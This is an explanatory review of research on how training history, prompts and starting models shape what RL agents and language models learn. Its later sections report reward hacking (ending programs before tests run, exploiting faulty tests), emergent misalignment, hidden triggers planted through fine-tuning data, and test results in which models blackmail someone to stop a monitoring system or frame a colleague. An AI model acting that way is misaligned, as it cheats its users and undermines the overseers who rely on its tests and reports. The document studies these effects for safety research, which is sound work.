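Knowing only an agent's last goal helps predict its preferences, as long as one also knows which features agents tend to learn. Adding the earlier stage raises the share of correct predictions by about ten percentage points. Knowing the order adds very little on average, because order effects are strong only when two goals share a feature and because the average includes one-stage agents, which have no order. Order mattered more when Brown and Young fitted the models to one-stage agents and then used them to predict two-stage ones.

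The full model is close to the limit for models of this kind. Fitting a value for each feature directly to each agent's choices, without using the training history, gives a loss of 0.125. The full model achieves 89 per cent of that method's improvement over equal odds, using 57 fitted numbers for all the agents together instead of 2,980. Fitting a separate value for each object lowers the loss to 0.092. This may be because some agents liked particular combinations, such as red crosses, more than their liking for red and for crosses would suggest, but a method with 7,152 fitted numbers will also match some random variation.

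To test whether the model could predict new cases, Brown and Young also held out a quarter of the training histories at a time. The loss on those histories was 0.153, only slightly worse than the 0.151 for all the data. This is close to recording a forecast before seeing the outcome, though the held-out agents had trained on the same colours and shapes in different combinations. Accuracy was lower, at 79 per cent, when the researchers excluded the times an agent reached neither object. That comparison probably includes more pairs in which the agent had little interest in either object.

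### One reward, different distractors

The two-stage agents' reward changed between stages, so they don't show that agents with the *same* reward function can end up with different values. An agent that still likes diamonds once earned reward for them. The distractors are a stricter test, because the rewarded object can stay the same while the other object in the maze changes.

In the model, a distractor matters because the agent sometimes goes to it by mistake and earns nothing. Each training step raises the hidden numbers for the goal's features in proportion to the probability of missing the goal, and lowers those for the distractor's features in proportion to the probability of reaching the distractor. If the goal and distractor share a feature, the two effects partly cancel. At the start, when the agent is equally likely to reach the goal, the distractor or neither, a feature that only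 the goal has gets an upward push of 2/3, and a shared feature gets 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

In the worked example, the goal is a red cross throughout. If the distractor is a red diamond, red doesn't help tell the two apart, and the simulated agent ends up with values of about 4.6 for cross and 0.7 for red. If the distractor is a blue cross, the values are about 3.5 for cross and 3.0 for red. Although both agents had the same reward function, the one trained with red diamonds would choose a green cross over a red ring about 98 per cent of the time, and the one trained with blue crosses only about 60 per cent. In the terminology of the goal misgeneralization experiments, the blue crosses turn ordinary mazes into distinguishing levels for the proxy goal "go to crosses".

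Brown and Young fitted their model to agents trained without distractors, then used it to predict the preferences of agents trained with them. The loss was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for equal odds and 0.190 for the model that ignores earlier stages, so the same rules of learning seem to apply when the surroundings change. But this test combines one-stage and two-stage agents, and none of the rival models leaves out the distractors, so these losses don't measure how far the distractors moved the agents' values. The shift from 98 to 60 per cent was calculated from the model using invented saliences rather than measured.

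### Head starts and chance

An early preference can also last without blocking. When two behaviours earn the same reward, ordinary reinforcement learning can favour whichever the agent already does more often. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* for an idealised learner that mixes several fixed policies. If two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely keeps increasing its lead over the other as long as some third policy earns less.

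Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, from the AI safety group where Young works, explains why with a simpler learner that chooses between single actions. Each training step strengthens an action in proportion to

(probability of the action) × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a learner chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the first two earn 1 while the third earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the first two actions each earn 0.5 more than average. The first gets a push of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. This makes the first action even more likely relative to the second, so its next push is larger still relative to the second's. Someone who knew only the rewards would have no reason to expect the learner to favor the first action over the second.

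Real training estimates these pushes from a limited number of attempts, so chance affects the result. Geodesic simulated learners that were equally likely to take either of the two best actions at the start. As in Hayden and Niv's juice example, early chance events largely decided which action each learner came to favour. The outcomes varied less when each training step used more attempts and made smaller changes.

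Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so a difference between two particular agents, such as the one trained on red crosses and the one trained on red diamonds, could be partly luck. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, and several had no preference between the yellow gem and the red line, although they could still find their way around. Brown and Young's averages are more reliable than their individual cases, since each feature appears in many training histories. But without repeated runs, one can't tell how much of their model's remaining error comes from chance, which no training record could predict, and how much comes from faults in the model.

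Every agent also had the same network design and learning algorithm, did the same kind of task and had at most two stages of training. The saliency matrix describes that design in those mazes, so a different network would need a new matrix. Of the four inputs to final values, the model receives the reward (the goals) and part of the environment (the distractors), estimates the learner's biases from other agents' behaviour, and leaves out chance. Its success is evidence that values can be predicted from these three inputs together, of which the reward function is only one.

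### Persistence in language models

Brown and Young eventually want to forecast the values of language models, which typically go through many stages of training. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* sets out the conditions this requires. A model's behaviour in new situations must have some structure, a few hidden variables must capture it, and the training process must be enough to predict those variables. Rules learned from some models must also apply to models trained differently. Brown and Young acknowledge that nobody has yet shown directly that the conditions about prediction hold for language models.

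Some evidence suggests that early values persist in language models. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate example answers, and it set most of the models' stances early on. Fine-tuning one Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when fine-tuned on a different set of examples.

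The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It usually changed the stances little, though one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When they built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference optimization could change the model's stances. Some of the persistence therefore came from the similarity of the paired answers rather than the strength of the values learned earlier.

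Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether a model's political preferences persist through further training. They fine-tuned 11 copies of a Llama model on survey answers with different mixtures of Democratic and Republican opinions, so that the copies ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Then they trained each copy further on new mixtures. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring any copy to an even balance if 40 to 60 per cent of the new answers were Democratic. Preference optimization on a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and it brought a strongly partisan copy back to the middle only if a clear majority of the new data expressed the opposite opinions.

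The order of training methods also mattered. Liu and colleagues combined preference optimization with a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. Models kept their original leaning best when preference optimization came first. Liu and colleagues suggest that preference optimization makes a model so confident that nearly all its sampled answers agree, leaving few differences in reward to learn from. This resembles blocking in the mazes, where an agent that already reached the goal had little reason to learn about the goal's other features. Brown and Young, however, kept the method the same and changed the order of goals.

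Forecasting how a language model's values will change is harder than showing that they persist. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) attempts to predict how training a model to follow one value will change its behaviour on many others, a task close to Brown and Young's. Predictions based on the model's internal activity as it applied each value were significantly better than predictions based on written descriptions of the values. A list of colours and shapes was enough to describe a goal in the mazes, but the name of a language model's value seems to leave out some of what determines how training on it will generalise.

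## Language models trained on one signal in different contexts

Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then train it further, by supervised fine-tuning on example answers or by reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the language model's own answers. The scoring rule is the reward function R, and what the model learned in earlier stages is part of its starting state, L.

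A language model's prompt is part of its environment, like the walls and objects in a maze, and developers can change it without changing how they score the answers. Suppose a coding model earns reward whenever its program passes some tests, and it learns to get the reward by ending the program before the tests can run. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The reward is the same whether the prompt was to write a working program or to get past the tests by any means, but the model learns to cheat its user in the first case and to follow instructions in the second.

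A standard formula, which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out, shows how the starting model matters. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀ × e^(r/β)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability of giving that answer and r is the answer's reward. If cheating earns 1 and honesty earns 0, training multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, that factor is 7.4. A model that cheated 10 per cent of the time at the start ends up cheating 45 per cent of the time, while one that started at 1 per cent ends up at only 7 per cent. With β = 0.1, both end up above 99 per cent. So strong training can make the starting model almost irrelevant to the behaviour it rewards. But this applies only to the prompts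 used in training, and the formula leaves open what the model will do with other prompts.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

In October 2025, two groups of researchers each published tests of *inoculation prompting*, a technique for training a model on answers that show an unwanted trait. Developers leave the answers unchanged but add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait, then remove the instruction when they use the model.

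Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, also trained with the Spanish instruction, gave 35 per cent of its answers in capitalised English, rising to 75 per cent when a test prompt asked it to be concise. When it was trained with an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered almost entirely in Spanish without the capitals.

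Tan and colleagues also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start expressing hostility to humans. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code. The instruction also worked for two other sets of training answers, one of which only expressed unusual tastes in art and music.

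The effect doesn't always follow the meaning of the instruction. In another test, GPT-4.1 wrote lists of random numbers while instructed to love owls. A second copy, fine-tuned on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. Instructions about loving owls prevented the increase, and so did one about hating them, but one about loving birds didn't.

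In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models on four tasks and checked whether the models still learned the useful part of the training.

| Task and model | Unwanted trait in the training answers | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems, Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes only the test shown | With two of four instructions, more correct solutions than before training |
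| Restaurant ratings, Llama 3 8B | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Maths, Gemma 2B | Always telling the user they are right | Most instructions that called the user's answer correct reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| Replies to Reddit posts, Qwen 2 7B | Hostility | Four of five instructions reduced hostility |

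Small changes in wording could matter a lot. On the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

Both papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the models imitated a fixed set of answers rather than producing their own and having them scored. These answers are only an analogue of a fixed reward. The results show that a prompt can change what a model learns from the same material, but they can't show that this also happens when a model learns from reward.

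### How a trait carries over to other prompts

Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the training answers less surprising. If the prompt already leads the model to answer in Spanish, training on Spanish answers changes the model little. In one experiment, they first taught Qwen to speak German when the prompt called it Alice and Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then fine-tuned it on German answers. After fine-tuning with an ordinary prompt, the model began speaking German as Bob too, but after fine-tuning with a prompt that called it Alice, it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Calling it Alice had no such effect without the first stage, so a prompt's effect depends on what the model has already learned. A similar experiment with capital letters worked less well.

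Wichers and colleagues put the idea into a simple equation. Let T₀ be how strongly the starting model shows a trait under an ordinary prompt, Tₛ how strongly it shows the trait when instructed to, and T* the level that training rewards. Training with the instruction moves the model from Tₛ to T*. A fraction k of that change carries over to the ordinary prompt, so the trained model's level there is

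T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ)

For example, suppose hostility runs from 0 to 100, the starting model is at 10 and the training answers are at 80.

| Level the instruction produces before training (Tₛ) | Level afterwards under an ordinary prompt, k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (an irrelevant instruction) | 80 | 45 |
| 45 | 45 | 28 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 0 | 5 |

If k is well below 1, even an irrelevant instruction makes the trait look weaker, because the test prompt differs from the training prompt. Wichers and colleagues checked for this with instructions such as "Answer in English", which worked much worse than ones that asked for the trait. They also estimated k directly by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on 32 combinations of training answers, instructions and traits. The estimates of k were consistently close to 1, and a little lower for large changes.

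The equation implies that the best instructions bring out the trait most strongly before training. In four of the five cases where Wichers and colleagues tested this, the correlation between an instruction's effect before training and its success was between 0.57 and 0.90. The model in the fifth case hadn't learned to follow instructions, so no instruction brought out the trait. The equation also implies that an instruction can block good traits. When the researchers tried to teach empathy without playfulness, asking for playful answers kept the model from learning either, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

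### Inoculation with an actual reward

Later experiments did keep a reward fixed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which a correct program would fail. The prompts described some loopholes, and models that learned to exploit them did so almost every time by the end of training. The researchers then scored the models from 0 to 1 on other misbehaviour, such as blackmailing someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system. Models that had learned to exploit loopholes under the usual prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had learned to do so under a prompt calling it acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit them.

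O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model for giving dangerous advice about money, health and extreme sports. When the training prompts were ordinary, the model misbehaved at close to the maximum rate, even on unrelated questions. When the training prompts told the model it was a misaligned assistant, it usually misbehaved only under those prompts. In at least one run, the misbehaviour spread beyond them, even though that run used the same reward and the same set of prompts as the others.

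The UK AI Security Institute found no clear benefit from inoculation. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-weight model, with six prompts, some forbidding hacking and some inviting it. The model learned to hack with all six, and the inviting prompts led to the most misbehaviour on two of the tests. They did only one training run per prompt, so chance could explain the differences. Still, inoculation may not work for every model.

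### Reinforcement learning from different starting models

Golechha and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour in publicly available models, as Anthropic had reported for its own. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on coding problems with the same three loopholes. In one set of runs, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In another, they left the loopholes out of the prompt, but had already trained the model on about 70,000 artificial documents describing them.

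All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes. The table shows how often some of them then misbehaved, both on average across six tests and on one test where the model could frame a human colleague for breaking the law.

| Starting model | Source of knowledge about loopholes | Average misbehaviour | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
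| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Documents | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | Documents | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |

The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, misbehaved barely more than a version trained with the loopholes closed. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from the documents alone. Reward can strengthen only behavior a model sometimes shows, so a starting model that never tries a loophole is never rewarded for using one.

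These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of the starting model. The rows for prompts come from the runs with the most misbehaviour. The Olmo models that read the documents were also fine-tuned differently, and the small one drifted somewhat towards misbehaviour even with the loopholes closed. The small model's two runs gave 65 and 39 per cent on the test about framing a colleague, so chance alone can make a large difference.

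In a separate experiment in 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning alone, with no documents about loopholes, to train GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a much wider range of coding tasks. Both models often hacked the tasks, and GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither developed a broadly misaligned persona. They scored close to zero on the same kinds of tests, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. The researchers also tried prompts that called hacking evil, so that every hack would defy an instruction, but still found no wider misbehaviour.

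Both models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, so they can develop broad misalignment. GPT-OSS 120B also changed little in the Institute's prompted runs, which suggests that something about that model matters. But the tasks differed too. A model with only three loopholes to learn may start to treat hacking as part of its character, whereas many different loopholes may teach it a collection of separate tricks. Nobody has yet trained Olmo and Kimi on both sets of tasks to test this.

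### Hidden or absent?

One objection to all these results is that the trait may still be there and could reappear under the right prompt. Wichers and colleagues assume this in their equation, since training continues until the model shows the trait at level T* *under the instruction*. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found, as expected, that their inoculated Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation), and 48.1 per cent of the time when the system prompt told them to be malicious and evil, as it had in training.

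A model that misbehaves under harmless prompts is more worrying than one that misbehaves when told to be evil, since the latter might just be obedient. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code, then tried prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The inoculated model gave misaligned answers under these prompts, but the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

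GPT-4.1 was also trained on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. Training it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, then testing it without that instruction, reduced this to almost nothing in most runs. Restoring the instruction during testing raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent, and even telling the model *never* to adopt an unexpected character raised it substantially. The equation can account for this only if k varies from prompt to prompt.

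The answers in a model's training data can create hidden triggers without any added instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, and the 20 per cent that contained fish were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Shard theory predicts this kind of dependence on the situation.

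The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that the model itself had written under an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, it later gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the training answers. Prompts that were only similar to it, or opposite in meaning, no longer produced any misaligned answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3 32B.

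A prompt's wording is an unreliable guide to whether it will bring a trait back. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its average activity on the inoculated training examples. In the 7-billion-weight model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often the prompt brought out misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the text of the prompts. For the capital-letters trait, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These are only correlations, but they suggest that good predictions require examining the trained model's internal activity.

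The low scores of GPT-OSS and Kimi after reinforcement learning show that a model can learn reward hacking without misbehaving on the tests where the Olmo models did. Both models could therefore still misbehave more widely under prompts closer to their coding tasks.

### What the starting model and prompt add

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to changing only the starting model. Before reinforcement learning, they trained copies of a model on different artificial documents about a special mode with a made-up name. In one set of documents, AI systems behaved badly in various ways in this mode but normally outside it. In another set, AI systems in this mode related everything to baking. The researchers then rewarded all the copies for giving dangerous advice under prompts that put them in the special mode. The copies trained on documents about varied bad behaviour misbehaved very little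 outside the mode in every run, but misbehaviour often spread beyond it in the copies trained on the baking documents.

The boundary was weaker than these results suggest. In a version with supervised fine-tuning, the model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time under an ordinary prompt. The rate rose to 38 per cent when the prompt mentioned a "sandbox" mode and to 51 per cent when it mentioned a "quarantine" mode, though neither prompt contained the made-up word. A comparison model that hadn't read the documents gave risky advice 49 per cent of the time under the ordinary prompt.

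Jose and Stastny tried to use training documents in place of an inoculation prompt, which keeps reward hacking from spreading to other behaviour. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The attempt failed, and the models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, higher than every run without the documents. Part of the increase appeared before reinforcement learning began.

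Another set of documents, which described reward hackers as *consequentialists*, who judge actions by their results, had the intended effect. After learning to hack, models that had read them gave many more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that models learn in pretraining. This would also help explain why O'Brien and colleagues had more success with a word that had no earlier associations.

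The reward alone predicted well what most of these models did in training. They usually learned to hack or give dangerous advice if it earned reward, except where a model never discovered the loophole. But the reward was a poor predictor of behaviour outside the training context. With the same reward for dangerous advice, misbehaviour under an ordinary prompt could be near zero or near the maximum, depending on the training prompts and on what the model had read beforehand. These two factors can affect behaviour outside the training context as much as whether the model received the reward at all.

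The starting model matters, but its effect isn't easy to predict. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny questioned the Llama model trained on the favourable documents. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own hacks. During reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than the other models, although anyone relying on those answers would have expected it to become less so.
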